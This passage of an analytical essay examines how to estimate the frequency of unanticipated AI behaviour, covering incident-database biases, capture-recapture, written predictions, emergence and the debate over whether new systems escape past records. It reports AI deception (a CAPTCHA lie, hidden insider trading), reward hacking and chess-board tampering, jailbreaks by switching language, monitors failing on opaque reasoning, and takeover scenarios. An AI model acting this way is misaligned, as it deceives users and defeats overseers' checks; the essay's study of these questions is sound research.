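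Reports from users can fill some of the gap. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects posts on the social network X about AI systems that seem to scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. These posts overrepresent dramatic behaviour seen by technically literate people whose employers let them share it. The paper concludes that the true rate is "almost certainly higher" than its data suggest, but that nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data. Those data would also be biased, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*) and can therefore look worse than careless companies.

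Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for their self-harm question and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but a single entry can cover thousands of events. Its 12 matches for 2025 included one based on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thinking and another based on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

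### Whether the entries are true

For decades people have told a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work perfectly, until somebody realised that the tank pictures were from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, and that the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the tanks are in sunshine. In others, a laboratory developed two rolls of film differently, or the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch.

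Branwen and several others searched for more than five years without finding a primary source for the tank story. Branwen concludes that the events probably never happened, and traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early neural network research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had put their training set together in a way that avoided the problem. The AI Incident Database still lists the story as an incident, titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and includes Branwen's inquiry among the reports on it.

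Another case in Branwen's collection did happen, but the flaw was deliberate. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. They wanted to see whether people could spot the flaw with the help of a tool that explains a classifier's decisions. The following year, an article presented it as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing. A count of unanticipated behaviour that relied on that article would wrongly include this case.

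Real cases can be hard to classify too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 of the database's incidents and finds that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three of the incidents it cites may not count as AI incidents under some definitions.

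Doubtful entries affect a frequency less than missing ones do. If five of the fifty entries in the opening example were false, the two estimates would fall from 1 to 0.9 percent and from 50 to 45 percent, whereas the choice of N and a changes the estimate by a factor of fifty. A false entry matters much more when an argument rests on one striking case.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, finds many arguments from selectively reported examples in research on AI scheming. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers and others in the field recorded the most impressive feats without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction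 between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, so that the impressive signs could be compared with all the others. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, and funding for the field soon dried up.

One of the best-known anecdotes about AI deception comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model is said to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and to have pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the researcher contributed to the lie.

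Even when a study reports how many trials it ran, its count of the unanticipated behaviour can still be unreliable. Researchers had language models play chess against a powerful program and counted how often the models cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8 percent. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence about o3. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that merely played badly would meet the definition.

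### What one verified case can establish

Researchers who publish single cases can answer part of this criticism, because one verified case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, however many uneventful runs they left out. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a language model managing a simulated stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers who ran the study call the result an "existence proof" and say explicitly that they draw no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

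The value of showing that a behaviour is possible depends on what people believed before. The CoinRun agent mattered because people might have thought that a correct reward was enough to produce the right goal. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so nearly any sentence has some chance of appearing. An alarming sentence from a model therefore shows very little, unless there was a serious reason to think the model couldn't produce it.

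Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish a single act from a tendency. In their example, a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and only repeated observation can distinguish the two. They apply the same test to AI, where a behaviour that does not recur may reflect random variation and the peculiarities of one prompt. This seems right for claims about scheming, which concern what a system tends to do. The test has less force against an entry like GenProg's empty list, where the claim is only that the behaviour occurred and the mechanism is clear.

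However, knowing that f is above zero is not enough to set a prior for a new system. Getting a number requires either information about N and a, or new data collected in a way that avoids the need for them.

### Counting from a list fixed in advance

The most direct correction is to choose the systems before anybody knows how they behaved. A laboratory could use its log of all the training runs it started last year as the sampling frame, meaning the list it samples from, then draw 200 runs at random and have reviewers examine every one. If 14 had produced behaviour that the team hadn't predicted, the estimate would be 7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 11 percent. This would be a better estimate of frequency than one based on thousands of submitted anecdotes.

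The laboratory would have to open its logs, including those of runs it abandoned, and settle beforehand what counts as a surprise and to whom. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes some of these choices explicit by counting how many events of a defined kind occur in a given period among a given set of subjects exposed to a given risk. For systems already in use, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting audit data and logs of near misses (failures that somebody caught before they took effect) directly from the companies that run them. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but the paper finds that the equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised.

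A sampling frame stops people from choosing which runs to report, but it can't correct for failures that everybody missed. If the reviewers overlook half of the surprises in the 200 runs, they will report a rate of 7 percent when the true rate is 14 percent, and nobody could detect the error from the sample alone.

Researchers could also publish their null results. Someone who looks for reward hacking in a new agent and finds none has learned something about f, but no catalogue currently collects such results. A null result is informative only if the search would probably have found the behaviour. Suppose that 30 percent of agents of some type hack their rewards. If a test catches 80 percent of those that do, a clean result lowers the probability that the agent hacks its rewards to about 8 percent. If the test catches only 20 percent, the probability is still about 26 percent. A report of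 a null result therefore needs to describe the search and, ideally, show how well it works on systems known to have the fault.

Summerfield and colleagues propose an easier correction in which every anecdote comes with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a description of the circumstances. Writing "in 3 of 400 runs" takes almost no extra effort and gives readers the denominator for that experiment. Readers would still not know how many similar experiments had produced nothing and remained unpublished.

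### Estimating what is missing

Statisticians use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents are missing from both of two incomplete lists. Suppose that database A contains 60 distinct incidents, database B contains 40, and 12 appear in both. A contains 12 of B's 40, or 30 percent. If an incident's chance of being in A doesn't depend on whether it is in B, then A contains about 30 percent of all incidents, and the total is about 60/0.3, or 200. The two databases contain 88 distinct incidents, so about 112 are missing from both. In general, the estimated total is the size of one list times the size of the other, divided by the number of incidents that appear in both.

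*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) uses a method of this kind on cases of the nerve disease ALS among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The correction raised the annual rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 for those who had deployed to the Gulf, and from 0.38 to 0.44 for those who hadn't. The lists had missed a larger share of the cases among the deployed, so the ratio between the two rates also rose, from 1.5 to 1.7. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly uses data on which reporting systems recorded each fatal incident to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded.

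For AI incidents, the main difficulty is that the lists may not be independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. If A and B both relied on the same newspapers, they might share 24 incidents instead of 12, and the formula would then give a total of 100 when the true total was still 200. Incidents that no newspaper covered would almost never enter either list, so the overlap would provide no evidence of them. Somebody also has to decide which entries describe the same event. Allmendinger and colleagues have done much of this work by merging three databases into 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor.

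The catalogues of specification gaming would fail the test of independence, because Krakovna compiled her list partly from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet has 62 entries, the Lehman collection has 32 anecdotes, and 17 cases appear in both, so the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 117. That estimate is too low because much of the overlap is copying. The two lists also do not cover the same kinds of behaviour.

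Capture-recapture can replace a guess about a, but not a guess about N, because even a perfect estimate of the number of surprises that occurred gives only N × f. If the 200 incidents came from 2,000 systems, f is 10 percent, and if they came from 200,000, it is 0.1 percent.

Without a second list, one can try a range of values for a. With 50 entries, 2,000 systems and a between 0.1 and 0.5, f lies between 5 and 25 percent. That range is wide, but all of it is above 2 percent, so it would be enough for someone who had decided to add a further safety check whenever the rate exceeded that level. If N could also be anything from 1,000 to 10,000, the range widens to between 1 and 50 percent, the same as at the start of this section. A laboratory could narrow the range for a by taking 50 surprises from its internal records and checking how many became public.

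*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. The simplest bounds of this type assume nothing about the missing cases. Suppose a survey asks 100 teams about their latest system, 60 reply, and 12 of those report a surprise. Then f is 12 percent if none of the other 40 teams had a surprise, and 52 percent if all of them did. If 30 of those 40 reply after a reminder and 3 of them report a surprise, the range narrows to between 15 and 25 percent. Following up with teams that didn't reply narrows the range much more reliably than arguing about what they would have said.

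A change in f, the number of failures per use, is easier to estimate than its level, because a, the chance of a report, cancels out if it stays constant from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare trends. The AI Incident Database's count for 2025 rose 55 percent. If the use of AI had tripled over the same period and the chance of a report had stayed constant, failures per use would have fallen by almost half. If the chance of a report had also halved, failures per use would have stayed almost the same. The shifts in media attention described above could easily be that large.

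### Predictions written down first

All of these methods assume that someone can tell which behaviours were unanticipated. Hindsight bias makes this difficult and leads people to undercount them. A researcher who sees an agent exploit a loophole may decide within a day that the loophole was obvious, and so never report it. Readers then discount the cases that do appear. But someone telling a good story has a reason to exaggerate the surprise. It is hard to know which error is larger.

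A dated, written prediction avoids both, and it also provides a denominator, because the forecaster has to commit to an answer for the systems that go on to behave normally. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, describes how this could work. An administrator gives a developer the results of some initial tests on a model, then describes a second set of tests, prevents the developer from running them, and asks whether the model will succeed at each. A judge compares the answers with what the model does. In Chan's example, the administrator is a regulator, who might ask for more tests or block the release if the developer did little better than chance.

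Chance is too low a standard when most of the results are the same. If a model passes 90 of 100 tests, a developer who predicts "pass" every time will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding anything about the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group of people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The developer shows understanding only by predicting better than this group. The share of the developer's predictions that fail measures how often that model surprises that developer on those tests.

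Chan acknowledges that testing developers' predictions of model behaviour could be pointless. People may be equally bad at predicting all models, which would leave little reason to test each developer separately. A developer who is unsure how a model will behave could also run more tests instead of making predictions. And a regulator who punishes developers for underestimating a model's capabilities will encourage them to overestimate. To counter this, Chan proposes assessing the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

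Companies already publish something a little like recorded predictions. In the United States, listed companies must describe the risks that investors would consider important, and may face legal liability if the description is misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each of their 1,901 incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed before the incident began, and found that 45 percent did. The other 55 percent were not necessarily unanticipated, because a company may foresee a harm and judge that it won't affect investors. Harms to democratic processes or to the supply of reliable information hardly appear in the filings. The 45 percent figure is also doubtful, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning as general as "our AI may cause harm" would match any harmful incident, so a match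 with it doesn't show that the company predicted that type of incident.

A useful prediction therefore has to be specific enough to fail, as OpenAI's predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were. It must also be about the result, not only the method. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. Summerfield and colleagues praise the study for testing carefully how far the behaviour generalises, and cite it as an example of work that registered parts of its analysis in advance. Registering an analysis prevents researchers from choosing a flattering way to count once they have seen the data, but it doesn't record what anyone expected the count to be.

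Evidence that the field had not anticipated such a result would require a separate exercise. For example, one could describe the experiment to researchers before publication, show them a list of possible outcomes that includes the real one, and ask how likely each is. Without the false outcomes, respondents could guess that any result worth asking about must be strange.

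## The view that new systems fall outside the past record

Even a complete count of past surprises is useful only if the next system resembles those counted. Some people deny that it does. Pessimists think the record understates the risk from new systems, because more capable systems can fail in ways that weaker ones could not. Optimists think it overstates the risk, because most of the catalogued agents were small programs optimising hand-written scores, whereas current language models learn from human text and human feedback. Since both groups deny that the old and new cases are exchangeable, both need to explain what has changed and why the change matters.

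### More is different

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that emergence lets machine learning systems change quickly. He expanded the argument in a series of posts, *More Is Different for AI* (2022). The series takes its title from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. One of the posts, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), gives four examples from the history of the field.

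Around 1995, cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large amounts of data. A gigabyte had cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. Around 2015, better hardware made deep neural networks practical. They tend to do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, but much better when both are plentiful. In 2020, GPT-3 turned out to be able to do new tasks, such as translation, when given a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. The last example, from 2021, is "grokking". Networks trained on small logic and mathematics datasets had learned all their training examples after 1,000 steps but got almost no new ones right. Their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise at around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

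Steinhardt concludes that predicting the future of AI by extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break. The four shifts he identifies are separated by gaps of about 20 years, 5 years and 1 year, so he expects breaks to become more frequent.

This base-rate argument counts trends instead of systems, but it has the same weakness as the catalogues. Steinhardt lists trends that broke and doesn't count those that held. For example, Wei and colleagues report that the relation between a language model's scale and its average prediction error spans more than seven orders of magnitude. Steinhardt acknowledges that his list probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects, though he expects his point to survive a more careful list. A recency effect alone could produce the shrinking gaps, since people remember more developments from last year than from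 the 1990s.

In the series' *Appendix*, Steinhardt calls extrapolating from four data points "pretty sketchy" and looks to other sciences for a prior. He finds emergence very common there, particularly in biology, which he considers the closest analogue to machine learning. This gives him more cases, but the prior then depends on whether biology is the right comparison.

Each of Steinhardt's four shifts gave systems a new ability, and none is an example of a failure. He sees opportunities as well as risks in such changes. Someone who expects new abilities to bring new kinds of misbehaviour needs a further argument.

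### Before and After

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give one argument for this view. They divide AI development into a period "before", when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, and a period "after", when they are strong enough to do both. They argue that developers can learn from failures only in the first period, but need methods that work in the second.

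Participants in the online discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quote an analogy from the book's online supplement. In the analogy, someone is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country, and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. The test is poor because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and take away the job. If an honest Bob would behave well in the town 99 percent of the time and a power-hungry Bob 95 percent of the time, good behaviour multiplies the odds that he is honest by only 1.04.

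The argument therefore depends on what a system could do without being stopped, and it doesn't require sudden progress. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a post setting out MIRI's case, Yudkowsky compares AI development to raising a dragon in a city. Lessons from the baby dragon have to work on the adult at the first attempt, whether the dragon takes a day to mature or a decade. He then imagines that two dozen things change between the baby and adult stages. Careful observers have seen early signs of twelve of them and people foresee six more, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for.

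How much those six matter depends on how likely each is to defeat the safeguards. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 47 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is 6 percent. We can't tell from a list of differences between the periods which figure is closer to the truth.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection to Yudkowsky in the same discussion. He points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although the two places differ in countless ways. He agrees that developers can't eliminate the risk that their methods will fail to carry over, but denies that this makes failure likely. He does accept the argument for an AI system that is working against its developers, because its behaviour when it has no chance of seizing power is a poor guide to its behaviour when it has one. So they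 mainly disagree about how likely AI systems are to have hidden hostile aims.

An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* considers this unlikely. He pictures a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. For the danger to stay hidden, one of these models would have to develop its own goals, care about nothing short of taking over the world, identify with future models and wait for one of them to act. He thinks developers would instead see increasingly large failures, so a disaster would mean that they "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant replies that developers may fix every failure they can see and still miss the one that matters at the last level of capability.

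### Models trained on human text

*More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine Asterisk, gives the best statement of the optimistic view. Collier worries about superintelligence too, but thinks the book ignores what people have learned from recent systems. The most capable models learn from human text, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When they have acted against people's interests, the reasons have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people engaged and makes the product more profitable.

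Collier's main example of a problem that developers brought under control is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such overt hostility was extremely rare. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she adds that supervision techniques have worked well in many cases. She could think of few cases in which people had failed to align an existing system because the problem was technically too hard.

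Language models differ from most of the catalogued systems because they are trained on human text. The CoastRunners agent had no information about the purpose of a boat race, whereas a language model's training data describes thousands of races. Such a model should be less likely to misinterpret what people want, but it may still do something else. Claude Sonnet 3.7's training data presumably included enough summaries to show that a summary requires an article, yet the model still made one up to satisfy the scoring code.

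Others in the exchange with Collier mentioned this kind of reward hacking as a counterexample. The companies behind o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had known about the problem before release and had not solved it in time. Collier answered that they could solve it but hadn't made it a priority. A forecast of how the next model will behave depends little on whether its developer is unable or unwilling to fix a fault. But if Collier is right, commercial pressure or regulation could quickly bring down the rate of such faults, which would change later forecasts.

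The success with Sydney also has to be judged against the number of users. If hostile outbursts affected only one user in a million each week, there would still be 700 cases a week among 700 million users. That would be an excellent record for a chatbot, but not for a system in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

Optimists expect developers to improve their safeguards as they go. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that this can happen incrementally as models develop. Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods which worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable ones. But she claims only that gradual progress gives people a fair chance, whereas they claim in their book that disaster is certain. She thinks their certainty requires a sharp break between present systems and the first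 dangerous ones. According to the book's supplement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, thresholds don't matter much to the argument.

### How abruptly abilities appear

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* describes three cases in which an ability rose abruptly as models grew larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent with 13 billion parameters and 80 percent with 175 billion. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models that wrote programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose very little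 over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

The paper compares predicting a model's performance on one task to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting it for a season. A model's overall error is an average over a huge range of text, so it can fall smoothly while performance on one task changes quickly. The jumps in task performance also look steeper because there were few models to compare. The GPT-3 family, for example, has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

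Some surprises have nothing to do with scale. The developers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players discovered by experimenting that the right inputs would get the game to discuss any topic, an ability that came with GPT-3.

A written expectation that turns out wrong is better evidence of surprise than a steep performance curve, and Wei and colleagues describe such a case. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training computation.

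Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in the BIG-Bench collection by hand, according to whether performance had stayed near chance up to some scale and then risen well above chance. They found no clear trend in which types of task behaved this way. A relatively low share of arithmetic tasks did, although arithmetic was one of the earliest known examples. A forecaster who knew that some abilities would appear suddenly could therefore not have used the type of task to predict which ones. The scale at which these abilities appear also varies between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 of the tasks where larger models from other families had not.

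### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and this explanation fits the three-digit sums. If the digits of a three-digit answer are independent, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to single-digit scores of 22, 43 and 93 percent, which climb much more steadily. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that when Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

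Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six tasks, the probability that smaller models assigned to the right answers rose with scale even while their accuracy stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on three tasks that required written answers, the jump remained when the scoring gave partial credit. The rise in probability also did not show at what scale accuracy would start to improve.

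*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tests the reply more directly. They took copies of models saved partway through training and scored them on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three measures improved markedly only after the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues conclude that continuous measures do not remove the tipping point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

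Their result partly helps forecasters. Pre-training loss is predictable, so once one family of models has passed a tipping point, developers can estimate when the next family will reach it, but the first family to pass it can still surprise them.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions* finds sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a genuine reorganisation inside small models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one measure but rises steadily on another. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts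 and subsets of data, and if it passes a check for an underlying mechanism.

For someone setting a prior, however, a smooth curve may be almost as hard to use as a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates the effect of the metric with a hidden score z that rises steadily with scale s:

z = a log s + b

A model passes a test when its score, z, exceeds a threshold, τ. Suppose z is now 40 and rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in scale, and the ability becomes useful at a τ of 60. The model will get there at 100 times its present scale. But if the estimate of τ is off by up to 5 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32 to 316 times. The forecast also depends on someone having thought to measure z, which won't have happened if the behaviour is unanticipated.

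### Sudden changes in misbehaviour

Most of this evidence is about abilities, and there is less about misbehaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues trained agents of different capability in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. One environment was a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the highway, but those with larger networks stopped it before it could merge. This left the car stuck but kept the more numerous cars already on the highway moving faster.

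A developer who had tested only the small networks would have seen no sign of this behaviour. The experiment supports the pessimistic view more directly than any of Steinhardt's examples, because the abrupt change is a failure. But the experiment used the kind of small agents with hand-written rewards that optimists set aside.

In language models, some trends towards worse behaviour have reversed. Jason Wei and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models answer questions truthfully. Larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, but Gopher, at 280 billion parameters, did substantially better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the test. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that produced eleven tasks on which language models got worse as they got larger. When Wei and colleagues tried those tasks on models of up to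 540 billion parameters, performance kept getting worse on only four. It fell and then recovered on six and improved on one, so extending the original trends would have given the wrong prediction for seven of the eleven.

So the possibility of abrupt change is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions. It supports the pessimistic view only if there is also a reason to expect the changes to be for the worse, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares give.

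### The charge of escaping every reference class

*But AI is Different* (2026), an essay on an AI policy blog, objects to the argument that new systems fall outside the past record. One of its examples starts with the claim that people can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia. The usual reply is that enslaved people had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. According to the essay, the same reply can be made to any base rate or analogy, because one can always imagine a future system extreme enough to break the comparison. It calls this "reference-class escape". Evidence from present systems then can't count against predictions about future ones, and well-informed people who agree on the facts can put the risk at anything from 1 to 50 percent.

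The essay also argues that this kind of reasoning has a poor forecasting record. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions from first principles about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

A commenter on the essay, who identified itself as an autonomous AI agent, pointed out that this argument applies to both sides. Putting AI in the same class as coerced populations is as speculative as excluding it. The same is true of the optimistic view described above, which exempts language models from the record of earlier agents. Another reader thought an exemption is reasonable if there is a clear mechanism behind it. Television and electricity did not automate all intellectual work, but neither had any obvious way of doing so.

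Collier makes a narrower version of the charge, calling the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares "selectively permeable to evidence" because, she says, they cite present systems that misbehave and dismiss those that behave well. In the discussion of *Contra Collier*, one of the book's defenders summarises its key argument as one about base rates, asking why people would get safeguards right this time when AI systems have got round them many times before.

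Giving successes less weight than failures is partly defensible, because a safeguard that fails an easy test will probably fail a hard one, while passing the easy test shows much less. But anyone who would lower their estimate after a failure must raise it after a success, because the estimate before a test must equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives the safeguards a 30 percent chance of holding when it matters, expects them to pass today's tests with 80 percent probability, and would lower their 30 percent estimate to 5 percent if the safeguards failed. That person must raise it to about 36 percent if the safeguards pass.

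### What makes the claim testable

The claim that a new system is different predicts nothing until someone specifies which difference matters and what it will lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in places in their book. In late 2022, companies trained language models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that such training leaves the knowledge in place, and that it is easier to remove the expression of a skill than the skill itself. If so, safeguards should keep failing when models work in conditions that the training did not cover.

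Researchers can test this on present systems. If the book's explanation gives a safeguard a 70 percent chance of failing in a new condition, and the rival view gives it a 20 percent chance, then a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the book's explanation by 3.5, and a success multiplies them by 0.375. People have to state the percentages before the test.

By this standard, Steinhardt's claim does fairly well. He predicted more abrupt shifts and offered to bet on them. A plausible example is models trained to reason at length before they answer, which *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* covers in a separate section. However, his offer didn't define what would count as abrupt, so a sceptic could call these models a continuation of earlier progress.

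The claim about Before and After is harder to test, because nobody would be around to record the worst outcome. In the discussion of *A non-review*, the alignment researcher who expects visible failures asked what evidence from current systems would change his opponents' expectations. One participant proposed a failure rate close to zero on problems within the models' abilities, so that models would almost never, for example, lie in their written reasoning or delete whole codebases. The same participant would also have accepted a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. Developers could in principle pass these tests, but the participant added that success probably wouldn't change their overall view. Another participant warned against the first test, because researchers who aim at zero will mistake falling rates for progress.

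### What each side should expect to observe

If Collier and the other optimists are right, safeguards developed on one model should mostly work on the next, with adjustments. New failures should have recognisable causes, such as commercial incentives or habits picked up from human text. Serious failures should follow milder ones of the same kind, giving developers a warning. If a safeguard that had worked for several generations failed completely in a slightly more capable model, that would be strong evidence against this view.

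Yudkowsky and Soares should expect such failures, particularly when a new model thinks in ways its monitors were not built to follow. In their book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, and the alarms its developers trained on earlier kinds of thought stop working. If models did start reasoning this way and the old monitors kept catching problems, that would be evidence against the book's account.

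The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, ten months after Collier's review, fits both the optimists' and the pessimists' accounts. As optimists expect, the models' apparent motive was easy to understand, and milder misuse of OpenAI's own systems had come first. But OpenAI's repairs had held for only days, which is what pessimists expect of safeguards in general. Yudkowsky's example allows for early signs of half of the important changes, so a visible failure does not contradict his view.

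Good behaviour is weak evidence for either side, because a model will behave well if it has no hostile aims, or if it has them but predicts that acting on them now would fail. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to convince a model that it had a real opportunity to take power and then watch what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could stage such an opportunity. They object that inferring a model's behaviour in the real case from its behaviour in the staged one requires a theory of how its mind works, and nobody has tested one.

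## How much the answer depends on the reference class

A forecaster who accepts that past systems are some guide to a new one still has to decide which past systems to use. A new coding agent that a company plans to sell, for example, could be grouped with trained machine learning systems in general, language models, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, the same company's other products, or programs that work on tasks with visible tests. Each of these reference classes has its own rate of reward hacking.

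Philosophers know this as the reference class problem. In his 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek describes it as arising when the probability of a single event changes with how one classifies the event. He argues that every account of probability faces a version of the problem unless the account is too uninformative to guide decisions. Many people had thought it a difficulty only for frequentists, who define probability as frequency. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, the coding agent has one probability of hacking its tests given that it is a language model, another given how its developer trained it, and so on, rather than a single probability. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of these probabilities to act on.

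The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrower classes match the new system more closely but contain fewer cases. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 earlier agents hacked their tests, including 2 of the 8 that were trained the same way as the new agent. The broad class gives a rate of 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 8 percent. The narrow class gives 25 percent, with an interval of 3 to 65 percent. A class defined by every detail of the new agent would contain only that agent, so it would have no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

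### An extreme case

The choice of reference class affects the answer most when nobody has direct evidence. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) gathers reference classes for the chance that AI far more capable than people will cause human extinction by 2070. Depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, the prior lies anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These figures can't be applied to the separate question of how often trained systems surprise their developers, but they show how far a prior can move when only the class changes.

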